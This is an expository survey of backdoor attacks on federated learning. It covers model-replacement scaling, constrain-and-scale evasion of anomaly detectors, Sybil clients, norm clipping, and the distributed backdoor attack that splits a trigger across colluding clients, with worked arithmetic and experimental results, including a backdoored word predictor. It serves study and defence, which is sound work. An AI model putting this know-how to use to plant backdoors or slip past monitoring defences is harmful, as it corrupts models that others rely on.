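# Distributed backdoor attacks on federated learning and the FoolsGold Sybil defence

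## Federated learning, backdoors and Sybil clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were collected, such as on phones or in hospitals and banks. A central server sends the current model to some of the participants (the clients), each of them trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to collect. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, a drug-discovery project of several large pharmaceutical companies and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

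Federated learning lets strangers contribute to a model that everyone then relies on. A malicious client can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a feature the attacker chose. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed a defence called FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose contributions look too alike. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the distributed backdoor attack, in which each of several colluding clients plants one piece of a pattern. It reported that the attack evaded FoolsGold and that the backdoor lasted longer than one planted by a single attacker using the whole pattern. But the distributed attack also used more attackers than the one it was compared with, and *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) argues that the field has attributed the effect of the extra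 attackers to splitting the pattern.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging (FedAvg) is the basic rule by which the server combines what clients send. At the start of round $t$ the server draws a random subset of clients and sends them the shared model $G_t$, which is in effect a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each chosen client starts from $G_t$, runs ordinary training on its own examples, usually several passes, and ends up with a local model $L_i$. It returns the difference $\Delta_i = L_i - G_t$, the client update. The server then computes

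$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

where $N$ is the total number of clients, $m$ the number drawn this round, and $\eta$ the server's learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves. This is the form that Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, use. With $\eta = N/m$ the new shared model is exactly the average of the local models. (Xie and colleagues divide by $m$ instead and choose a smaller $\eta$, so $\eta = 1$ in one paper and $\eta = 0.1$ in another can describe the same step.)

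Suppose there are 100 clients, the server draws 10, and one of the 10 is malicious. One model parameter is currently 0.50. The nine honest clients return small updates that mostly cancel (+0.03, −0.02, +0.01, −0.04, +0.02, +0.05, −0.01, −0.03 and +0.01) and sum to +0.02. The malicious client wants the parameter at 1.50, so it returns +1.00, which brings the total to 1.02. With $\eta = 10$, the server adds a tenth of that total and the parameter becomes 0.602. With $\eta = 1$, the value in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, it adds a hundredth and the parameter becomes about 0.510. Averaging therefore dilutes the malicious update to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, and honest training in later rounds may well undo even that. Attackers usually compensate by scaling up the malicious update before sending it.

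McMahan and colleagues originally weighted each client by its number of training examples. Clients report that number themselves, and Fung and colleagues point out that an adversary can inflate it by cloning its dataset. Equal weights, as in the formula above, prevent this, and Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give that as their reason for using them in *BackFed*. However, an adversary can still gain influence under equal weights by enrolling more identities.

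The figures of 100 clients and 10 sampled per round come from McMahan and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, and much of the attack literature copied them. Real systems are far larger. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimated that a realistic mobile deployment has ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 sampled per round.

### What the server receives

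The data on one phone reflect one person's habits, so no client's dataset looks like the population as a whole. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting the digit images by label, cutting them into 200 shards and giving two shards to each of 100 clients, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still worked, but the same network with the same settings needed more than 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with about 20 when they shuffled the data first. Later experiments mostly use a milder method that draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, where a smaller parameter gives a more uneven mix. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set this parameter to 0.9, and Dao and colleagues set it to 0.5.

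This diversity makes malicious updates hard to detect. Honest updates vary widely, and a client with unusual but genuine data may send one that looks very odd. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the server should by design accept local models that have low accuracy and differ greatly from the shared model, because federated learning is meant to learn from unusual data. The server also cannot inspect the training examples behind a suspicious update, because they never leave the client.

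Updates also reveal information about the data used to train them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a next-word predictor with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user recently typed. The paper's remedy, secure aggregation, is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the true values are 5 and 3 and the mask is 40, the server receives 45 and −37, which still add up to 8. The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a fixed number, which makes each masked value look uniformly random. If a phone loses its connection, its masks no longer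 cancel, so the other clients hold encrypted fragments that let the server rebuild the missing masks. The protocol tolerates up to a third of the clients dropping out.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which protects malicious clients as well as honest ones. *CQSA* (2026), a paper on quantum versions of the protocol, describes this as a limit on the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the server can detect neither that the sum includes a malicious model nor who sent it. Defences that compare clients with one another need to see their individual updates, and Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes secure aggregation is off. In 2019, Sun and colleagues hoped that cryptographic range proofs might let a server enforce a size limit on updates it cannot read, though doing so efficiently was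 then an open research problem.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, then gives the attacker's chosen answer, called the target label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to complete chosen sentences with a chosen word. These triggers occur naturally, so nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use. The attacker must add a pixel-pattern trigger, such as a few coloured bars in the corner of an image, to the input. Xie and colleagues split this kind of trigger into pieces in their image experiments.

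Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to leave untouched. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger, and not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target label. If $x \oplus g$ is an input $x$ with the trigger $g$ applied, $y$ its true label and $y^*$ the target, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

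Excluding images that already belong to the target class changes the measured success rate. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images. If the target is "bird", 1,000 of the images are already birds, so the test uses the other 9,000. If the model labels 7,200 of those as birds, the success rate is 80%. Counting the real birds would give a failed attack a success rate of about 10%, the figure Bagdasaryan and colleagues report for a pixel-pattern attack that failed completely. For the green cars, they instead measure success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs. Success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

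Untargeted attacks instead try to make the model bad at everything. Cao and Gong used fake clients to pull the shared model towards a randomly initialised one. On one dataset, this cut accuracy by 32% with one fake client for every ten genuine ones, even though the server used trimmed averaging, which discards extreme values. Any accuracy check would reveal this damage, but a backdoor is harder to notice because the defender usually does not know what to test for.

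Label flipping falls between the two. The attacker relabels ordinary examples of one class, say handwritten 1s as 7s, and adds no trigger, so the model misreads every 1 and clean accuracy on that digit collapses. The boundary is not always sharp, since Sun and colleagues call the attack a backdoor when the model misreads 7s as 1s only for selected writers, whose handwriting acts as a trigger.

### What the attacker controls

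Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls one or several clients. The attacker chooses those clients' training data and how they train, can alter the resulting model before sending it, and can change approach from round to round. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or anything the honest clients do. Most later work makes the same assumptions.

Researchers distinguish attacks that poison a client's training data from attacks that manipulate its update. In data poisoning, the client trains as instructed but on altered examples. In update manipulation, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or with the update itself, for instance by scaling it up. An attacker can easily do both. In some of Xie and colleagues' experiments, malicious clients train on images with a trigger and then scale up the resulting update.

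Papers differ more on what the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues assume it does not know the server's aggregation rule. Sun and colleagues assume it knows the exact size limit the server enforces on client updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume it knows the server's anomaly detector. A well-informed attacker is a harder test of a defence.

### Sybils

A Sybil is one of several client identities controlled by the same adversary. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot in practice stop one participant from posing as many. If the system demands proof of effort from each newcomer, a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate one can still pass as ten, and it can pass as any number if the checks do not all happen at the same time.

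Federated learning has a central server that could act as such an authority, but many designs let clients join and leave freely. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) says this openness makes the method inherently susceptible to Sybils. Cao and Gong compare compromising genuine phones with creating fake clients. To compromise genuine phones, an attacker must get past their security software or pay for access to devices that are already infected, and the compromised share of clients in a production system is usually tiny, perhaps 0.01%. The attacker can instead run many fake clients on one computer with a free Android emulator. Fung and colleagues assume that the adversary can get past any account check by creating accounts or hijacking honest ones.

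Fake clients are limited by their lack of genuine data. Cao and Gong's sabotage needs none, and *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) accordingly describes the adversary with fake clients as the one who needs the least knowledge and ability. A backdoor attacker, however, has to preserve clean accuracy, so it needs ordinary training examples as well as backdoored ones. Sun and colleagues concede that the ordinary examples may be hard to obtain in practice. Public data would probably be enough for some tasks.

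Fung and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit, and added Sybils whose 1s were labelled 7. One Sybil caused 35.9% of 1s to be misread as 7s, and two caused 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two points. The set-up favours the attack, since only one honest client held correctly labelled 1s and two Sybils outnumbered it. It still shows that the attack's success depends on how many honest clients hold data that contradicts it, which can be far fewer than the honest majority overall.

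### When malicious clients take part

An attacker cannot choose the round in which the server draws its clients. Experimenters can, and their choices have a large effect on results.

In a single-shot attack, each attacker submits one scaled update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used one client in one round. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, four attackers submitted their updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker used for comparison submitted its update in round 18. In a repeated attack (also called multi-shot or continuous), the attackers send unscaled updates over many rounds, and each contribution has to build on the last before honest training erases it.

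In repeated attacks, the number of malicious updates depends on how clients are selected. Xie and colleagues used forced participation, placing every attacker in every round and filling the remaining places with honest clients, partly to remove the noise of random selection. With four attackers, 40% of the clients in each round are malicious. Under random participation, attackers are as likely to be selected as honest clients. If 4 clients in 100 are malicious and the server draws 10, about 65% of rounds contain no attacker, and all four are selected together roughly once in 18,700 rounds. Over 100 rounds, forced participation produces 400 malicious updates, while random participation produces about 40. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to forced participation on these grounds in *Beyond Traditional Threats* and test single-shot attacks instead. Dao and colleagues mainly use random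 sampling with 10% of clients malicious, or one attacker per round on average.

Sun and colleagues compared random sampling with an attacker who appears at fixed intervals, and found the fixed schedule only slightly more effective. But their attackers all pursued the same complete task, so the result is weak evidence about an attack that is divided among clients and whose parts may need to arrive close together.

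The schedule also determines what a success rate measures. Lian and colleagues use "exposure" for success measured while malicious updates are still arriving, and "persistence" for success after the last malicious update, when only honest clients are training. A high success rate under forced participation is evidence of exposure, but the backdoor may still fade quickly once the attackers stop, even if it reached 100%.

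## Model replacement and the arithmetic of averaging

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train one client on backdoored examples and return its update like any other. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach. Averaging dilutes the update, and they found that the shared model soon forgets the backdoor unless the server keeps selecting malicious clients. In their alternative, model replacement, the attacker uses the averaging rule to calculate the single update that would make the server's next model equal to the attacker's own.

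### Deriving the scaled update

Let $X$ be the model the attacker wants everyone to receive, accurate on ordinary inputs but with the backdoor in it. The attacker trains $X$ from the current shared model $G_t$ on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples. Putting $G_{t+1} = X$ into the averaging rule, with $\Delta_{\text{mal}}$ for the malicious update, gives

$$X = G_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\Delta_{\text{mal}} + \sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i\Big)$$

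and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - G_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i$$

The attacker knows $G_t$ and $X$ but cannot see what the honest clients send, so it drops the last term and submits $\gamma(X - G_t)$, with the scaling factor $\gamma = N/\eta$. The server then ends up with

$$G_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i$$

which is the attacker's model plus the step that the honest clients would have made in that round anyway.

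The image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues use $N = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, so the scaling factor is 100. In the earlier example, the parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 1.50, a difference of +1.00, so the attacker sends +100. The nine honest updates add 0.02, the server divides the total of 100.02 by 100, and the parameter becomes 1.5002. Without scaling, it reached about 0.510. With $\eta = 10$, the factor is 10 and the parameter becomes 1.502.

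A server that adopts the full average of the local models has $\eta = N/m$, so the scaling factor is $m$, the number of clients in the round, or 1,000 if the server averages 1,000 phones. Sun and colleagues weight clients by their number of examples and sample 30 per round with a server learning rate of 1, which makes the factor about 30 for a client with a typical amount of data. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil* that reporting a false dataset size can have the same effect as scaling in Multi-Metrics, a 2023 defence that weights accepted updates by each client's reported dataset size.

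The derivation depends on the honest clients' combined update being small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that honest updates start to cancel as the model converges. Early in training, all clients learn the same things, such as frequent words or common shapes, so their updates add up to a large step that overwrites the backdoor. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data.

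"Cancel" is slightly too strong a word, because they also report that honest updates were almost orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and orthogonal updates merely fail to reinforce each other. Nine orthogonal updates of equal length sum to a vector three times as long as one of them, rather than nine times. With $\eta = 1$ and 100 clients, the server then divides this sum by 100, so the honest updates shift the attacker's model by 3% of the length of a single honest update.

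The approximation is rougher when the server applies the full average. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) had every client take part in every round and used the plain mean. They report that the honest deviations did not cancel in their training, so they replaced the full factor with a smaller one between 1 and $N$. The best value depended on the data and was higher when the clients' datasets were more alike. The exact formula is therefore better treated as an upper reference point than as the best setting in every case.

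### Scaling by less than the full factor

With a smaller factor the server moves only part of the way to the attacker's model. Leaving out the honest updates,

$$G_{t+1} \approx G_t + \frac{\gamma\eta}{N}(X - G_t)$$

When $N/\eta = 100$, a factor of 50 covers half the distance and puts the example parameter at 1.00; a factor of 20 puts it at 0.70. The backdoor's success need not fall in the same proportion, because a classifier outputs whichever label scores highest, and a partial move can be enough to make that the attacker's label.

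Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the scaling factor on their word-prediction task, where $N/\eta$ was 100. With a factor of 100, the next shared model always completed the trigger sentence as the attacker wanted. The success rate was still high at lower factors, and factors above 100, which overshoot $X$, did not break the model's accuracy on ordinary text. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing $N$ and $\eta$ exactly. A smaller factor also makes the submitted model harder to single out, because the model stays closer to the shared one and is more accurate on ordinary text.

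### Trading backdoor strength against looking abnormal

Secure aggregation hides a scaled update completely. A server that reads individual updates, however, will notice one many times longer than its neighbours. For this case Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose constrain-and-scale, which puts the server's suspicion into the attacker's training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

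The first term is the usual classification loss on ordinary and backdoored examples together, so it is low when the model does both tasks well. The second term grows with whatever the server's detector treats as abnormal, such as distance from the shared model. An $\alpha$ near 1 gives the attacker a strong backdoor that may stand out, and lowering it helps the model blend in but may weaken the backdoor. The attacker still scales the result before sending it.

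If a detector checks only size, the attacker can use a simpler method, train-and-scale, which means training without any constraint and then scaling only as far as the size limit allows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this worked better than constrain-and-scale against size checks, but that constrain-and-scale worked better against a detector that measures the cosine similarity between each submitted model and the previous shared model. FoolsGold, which compares client updates with one another, also fails to identify a lone scaled update as a Sybil, because scaling changes the update's length but not its direction.

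An attacker can be hard to detect because honest clients also submit unusual models. To test whether the server could reject models with poor accuracy, Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 further rounds on an image model that had already reached 91% accuracy. During those rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model with 10% test accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected all such models would lose a good deal of genuine data.

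The size of the malicious update also depends on which backdoor the attacker wants to plant. With the factor fixed at 80, teaching the word model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. The more common word "amazing" took 37.3, and the rare word "palatable" took 89.5. A size limit between these values would therefore block some backdoors and admit others.

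These tests cover a handful of detectors chosen by the attack's designers, and the attacker knew each detector in advance. They show the detectors of 2018 and 2019 were weak, but they do not support the paper's broader claim that anomaly detection would be ineffective "in any case".

### What happened after one update

For the image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues spread the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images over 100 clients and sampled ten clients per round. They trained a small version of ResNet18, a standard image network, with 2.7 million parameters. They tried three natural triggers, each with the target label "bird": green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls. The dataset holds only 30, 21 and 12 such images, respectively. They kept three of each for testing and gave the rest to the attacker, so no honest client held a green car with the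 right label. They say the attack also succeeds when honest clients hold similar images, but the model then forgets the backdoor faster.

The much larger word-prediction experiment used 83,293 Reddit users as clients, each with between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017, and the server sampled 100 of them per round. The model was a recurrent network with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. With $\eta = 800$, exact replacement requires a factor of about 104, and the experimenters used 100.

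In the single-shot test, one malicious client took part in one round, after five clean rounds and before 95 more. The shared model's backdoor accuracy immediately jumped to almost 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop. Backdoor accuracy then declined at a rate that varied by backdoor. A client that poisoned its data without scaling its update failed to introduce the backdoor.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic, since a server that adopts $X$ also adopts whatever $X$ has learned. The experiment mainly adds evidence that one client with little data can train an $X$ that keeps its ordinary accuracy, and that a single round of honest updates does not remove the backdoor. The same approach put ten backdoor sentences into one update. The next shared model was at least 90% accurate on each sentence and lost less than 1% on its main task, although the norm of the malicious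 update grew with each sentence.

The low server learning rate also exaggerates the difference between the scaled and unscaled attacks, because it dilutes an unscaled update ten times as much as full averaging would. The unscaled attack would probably still have failed in a single round with full averaging.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that model replacement also works with pixel-pattern triggers, the kind that Xie and colleagues later divided among clients. However, the malicious client must train on 20,000 ordinary images, 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With fewer, its model overfitted and labelled most inputs as birds. In the car experiments, the attacker used only 640 ordinary images, the same number as every other client.

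### How many clients the attacker needs

In a second set of runs, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured mean backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds in which the server sampled clients at random. On CIFAR-10, a model-replacement attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. The first attacker's single client sent about 10 updates, while the second attacker's 20 clients sent about 200 in total.

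For word prediction, 0.01% of the clients, about eight of 83,293, were enough for 50% mean backdoor accuracy. At 100 clients per round, the server would select one of those eight about once in 100 rounds. The result is therefore close to that of the single-shot attack, averaged over runs in which the server selected the attacker at better or worse times for the attack.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' "How to Backdoor Federated Learning" gives two figures for how many clients data poisoning needs to match model replacement. In the introduction, model replacement needs 8 clients out of 80,000 and data poisoning needs 400 (0.5%), a fifty-fold difference. In the results section, model replacement needs 0.01% of clients and data poisoning needs 2.5%, or about 2,080 of 83,293, a 250-fold difference. The abstract of the 2020 conference version gives no number, only the claim that model replacement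 "greatly outperforms" data poisoning. The 2.5% figure is probably better because it accompanies the plotted experiment, but fifty-fold is the safer advantage to cite.

### Norm clipping

Model replacement needs a long update, which suggests an obvious counter: cap the length. In norm clipping the server picks a limit $M$ and replaces each update by

$$\Delta_i' = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|_2 / M\right)}$$

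where $\|\Delta_i\|_2$ is the update's ordinary Euclidean length. An update no longer than $M$ passes unchanged. With $M = 3$, the server divides an update of length 60 by 20, which keeps its direction but removes most of its force.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping against an attacker who knows the clipping threshold $M$ and trains its update to stay within it. With 30 clients per round, an update of length 3 can move the shared model by at most 0.1, so the attacker has to find a backdoored model within that distance of the current one. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each. The attacker aimed to make the model classify the 7s of 30 particular writers, around 300 images, as 1s. One attacker took part in every round.

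The backdoor survived a limit of 5 on the length of each update, but a limit of 3 largely stopped it with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. Adding a little random noise to the model also weakened the attack at the limit of 5. Even without a defence, the attack weakened once fewer than 1% of users were malicious.

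Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping combined with noise less effective. In their word-prediction test with 1,000 clients per round, settings strict enough to stop the attack also sharply reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. At looser settings, the attack worked for some sentences once the attacker held 5% of the places in a round. The results probably differ because honest clients in the digit experiment could hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, and so could repair the damage, while hardly any Reddit user would happen to write the attacker's trigger sentence. Clipping works well when the backdoor needs a larger update than honest training does, which depends on the task.

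Newer evidence favours the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and of every honest update, and had it stretch each malicious update to exactly the permitted length. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client among 20 could then defeat clipping at any limit that still let the model learn. No real attacker would know that much, but they deliberately chose a worst case, as cryptographers do, reasoning that a defence that survives it will also survive weaker attackers. They also report that servers can now enforce a size limit efficiently, which was still an open problem in 2019. Zero-knowledge proofs let a client prove that its update is short enough without revealing it.

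### Whether real attackers would scale

Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about how far model replacement belongs in a realistic threat model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reject it for two reasons. Earlier work justified scaling by assuming that secure aggregation hides the updates, but more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use secure aggregation. They also report that scaling can noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy, and conclude that an attacker who cares about stealth should never use it. They therefore assume random sampling, 1–10% malicious clients and no scaling.

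Their survey is less damaging to the attack than that summary suggests. Five of the nine industrial platforms it covers lack secure aggregation. Three of those five offer homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read and so can also hide individual updates. The other two are simulators, not systems for live deployment. Seven of the nine platforms come with no robust aggregation rule, and a scaled update has nothing to evade if the server can read the updates but never checks them.

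The point about accuracy is stronger, though it conflicts with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' measurements. They submitted their updates when the shared model was near convergence and trained the malicious client at a low learning rate, which keeps $X$ close to the shared model. An attacker who cannot choose its round may have to scale its update when the model is further from convergence. Chen and colleagues also object to forced participation. They calculate that an attacker who wants at least four of its own clients among the ten sampled in nearly every round has to control about 70 of the 100. This objection has little force against a single-shot attack, which needs only one selection.

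Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, also call model replacement less realistic, because they think it requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation. They do not test this claim, and it does not fit the derivation, in which the attacker needs control of one client and a rough idea of $N/\eta$, and the server does the averaging. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which describes a voting-based defence, instead treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat, because the attack leaves ordinary performance intact and is hard to detect.

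Sun and colleagues put a deployment of ten million phones, with 1,000 sampled per round, at the upper end of what is realistic. If an attacker had compromised 0.01% of those phones, as Cao and Gong estimate, one of them would be sampled about every ten rounds. But under full averaging the scaling factor would be 1,000, and even a modest limit on update size would remove most of the update's effect. The attack is realistic against a server that averages whatever it receives, but if the server clips updates, one client in one round will often not be enough, which gives the attacker a reason to use several.

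### Several attackers, one backdoored update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues already allowed for several attackers. When the server happened to pick more than one malicious client in a round, those clients divided the scaled update so that their shares added up to a single backdoored model. With $z$ attackers each sends

$$\frac{1}{z}\cdot\frac{N}{\eta}(X - G_t)$$

and the server's sum is the same as before. Four attackers facing a factor of 100 scale by 25 each. Sun and colleagues assume the same even division.

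Dividing the update among several clients weakens every defence that judges clients one at a time. Clipping limits what each client contributes but not how many clients the attacker has, so five malicious clients sending updates of the maximum length can push the model five times as far as one. In a word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, five malicious clients among 100 in a round reached 50% backdoor accuracy while keeping their updates within the normal range of sizes.

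The attackers in these experiments collude but don't split the trigger. Each submits a share of the same update towards one model $X$, which has learned the complete backdoor. Their shares therefore point in exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, which is the pattern FoolsGold is designed to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, crediting Fung and colleagues, that attackers could avoid this by breaking the update into orthogonal pieces. Xie and colleagues instead divided the trigger itself, so that each attacker trains on different poisoned data.

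## Splitting a trigger across clients: design and first experiments

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), Xie and colleagues had each malicious client train on one piece of a trigger, then tested the shared model on inputs with the whole trigger, which no client had trained on. The malicious clients have only the target label in common.

### The pieces and the objective

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The whole trigger is four white bars in the top left corner, arranged two by two with small gaps between them. Each bar is four pixels wide and one pixel high, so the trigger covers 16 pixels, about 2% of the image. One client adds the upper left bar to 20 of the 64 images in each training batch by turning its four pixels white, and relabels those images as 2s. Three more clients do the same, each with one of the other bars. To test the attack,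 the experimenters add all four bars to an image of another digit, such as a 7, and count a success if the model classifies it as a 2.

The method also works on non-image data. Xie and colleagues used loan records from the lending platform Lending Club, with 91 numerical features each, and divided them by US state into 51 clients. The model predicts a loan's status, such as "Current" or "Charged Off". They picked six features that a clean model mostly ignores, including how many bankruptcies and tax liens the borrower has, and gave two to each of three malicious clients. Each client set its two features slightly above their normal maximum and relabelled the altered records as fully paid loans that did not meet the credit policy. Only 1,988 of about 2.26 million records really have that status. To test the backdoor, they altered all six features in each record.

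If $g_i$ is the piece that malicious client $i$ holds, the client looks for the local parameters

$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w_i}\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{poisoned}} \Pr[G_{t+1}(x_j \oplus g_i) = y^*] + \sum_{j \in \text{clean}} \Pr[G_{t+1}(x_j) = y_j]\Big)$$

The first sum is high when examples with the trigger piece $g_i$ get the target label, and the second is high when ordinary examples keep their correct labels. A single attacker has the same objective, but with the whole trigger $g$ in place of $g_i$. The formula refers to the next shared model $G_{t+1}$, which also depends on the other clients' updates, but in the experiments each malicious client minimised an ordinary classification loss on its mixed batches.

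No client's objective includes the whole trigger, and nothing in training rewards the model for recognising the pieces together. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the model responds to the combination.

Xie and colleagues gave the two attacks about the same total number of trigger pixels in the training data. The distributed attackers had between 96.4% and 99.2% as many as the single attacker, depending on the dataset. Because each image they poisoned carried four white pixels instead of the single attacker's 16, they could poison about four times as many images.

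### Scaling the pieces

The single-shot version of the attack uses model replacement, with client $i$ sending $\gamma(X_i - G_t)$ for its own backdoored model $X_i$. Xie and colleagues used a factor of 100, a server learning rate of 0.1 and $m = 10$ clients per round. Their server multiplies each update by $\eta/m$, so the effective scale is

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{\eta}{m} = 100 \times \frac{0.1}{10} = 1$$

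and each scaled update replaces the shared model with $X_i$, apart from the small step that the honest clients add.

The paper gives the scaling factor as $\gamma = \eta/N$ and credits Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose formula is the inverse, $N/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and ten clients, the paper's formula would shrink the malicious update to a hundredth of its size. The experiments use a factor of 100, which matches $N/\eta$, so the error is almost certainly only in the notation. *Beyond Traditional Threats* gives the factor correctly but inverts the fraction in the averaging rule. Anyone reproducing these attacks should check the effective scale instead of copying the formulas from either paper.

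At an effective scale of 1, the first attacker's model becomes the shared model. The second attacker, two rounds later on MNIST, starts from a model that already contains the first bar's backdoor, and it has to add its own bar without erasing the first. The third and fourth do the same, so the attackers combine the pieces one after another, not through the server's averaging. In the repeated attack, the server averages the updates for all the pieces in every round. A result for one version therefore may not hold for the other.

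### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets. Tiny-ImageNet, the largest of the image sets, has 200 classes of photographs.

| Dataset | Clients | Malicious clients | Piece held by each | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4 | Bar 4 pixels wide | Digit 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4 | Bar 6 pixels wide | Bird |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 4 | Bar 10 pixels wide, 2 high | Bullfrog |
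| Loan records | 51 | 3 | Two altered features | Fully paid, outside credit policy |

Tiny-ImageNet had the most uneven division of data among clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 against 0.5 for the other two image datasets. The models ranged from three fully connected layers for the loan data to a full ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Malicious clients trained longer than honest ones, making ten passes over their data per round on MNIST instead of one.

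The repeated attack used forced participation. On the image datasets, it began only after the model had converged, which took 10 rounds on MNIST, 20 on Tiny-ImageNet and 200 on CIFAR-10. When Xie and colleagues poisoned from the start, clean accuracy was low and the model had difficulty converging. These results therefore describe an attacker who joins after the model has converged and is always selected.

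### Success while the attack runs

The distributed attack had a higher success rate than the single attacker in every repeated-attack experiment, and on MNIST its success rate also rose faster. The shape of the trigger made little difference. The distributed attack still had the higher success rate when Xie and colleagues split the ICLR conference logo into its four letters and a pair of glasses into four parts. Its success rate was also stable when they varied the Dirichlet parameter from 0.08 to 10, a value at which the clients' datasets are nearly alike.

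Under the distributed attack, the whole trigger worked better on the shared model than any single piece, and its success rate rose sooner. It could work well even when some pieces worked badly. Individual pieces had little effect on the single attacker's model, which is less surprising because that attacker had never trained on a piece alone.

Xie and colleagues found it striking that a pattern absent from every client's data outperformed the patterns the clients had trained on. This is possibly because each client ties its own bar to the label 2, so an image with four bars contains four cues for the same answer. The model can add up these cues without learning anything about the whole pattern. Lian and colleagues later found that the best single piece often works almost as well as the whole trigger, which fits this explanation better than the idea of one composite trigger.

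In the single-shot experiments, both attacks reached a high success rate on all four datasets after the last update. Splitting the trigger made little difference at that point, but Xie and colleagues report that it made the backdoor fade more slowly.

### Four attackers against one

All these comparisons set four malicious clients, or three on the loan data, against one. In the repeated attack on the image datasets, the server therefore received four times as many malicious updates from the distributed attackers as from the single one. The experiments changed both the number of attackers and the division of the trigger at once, so they cannot show which produced the advantage. Xie and colleagues mention in a footnote that an attacker could also put the whole trigger on several clients, but they did not test this.

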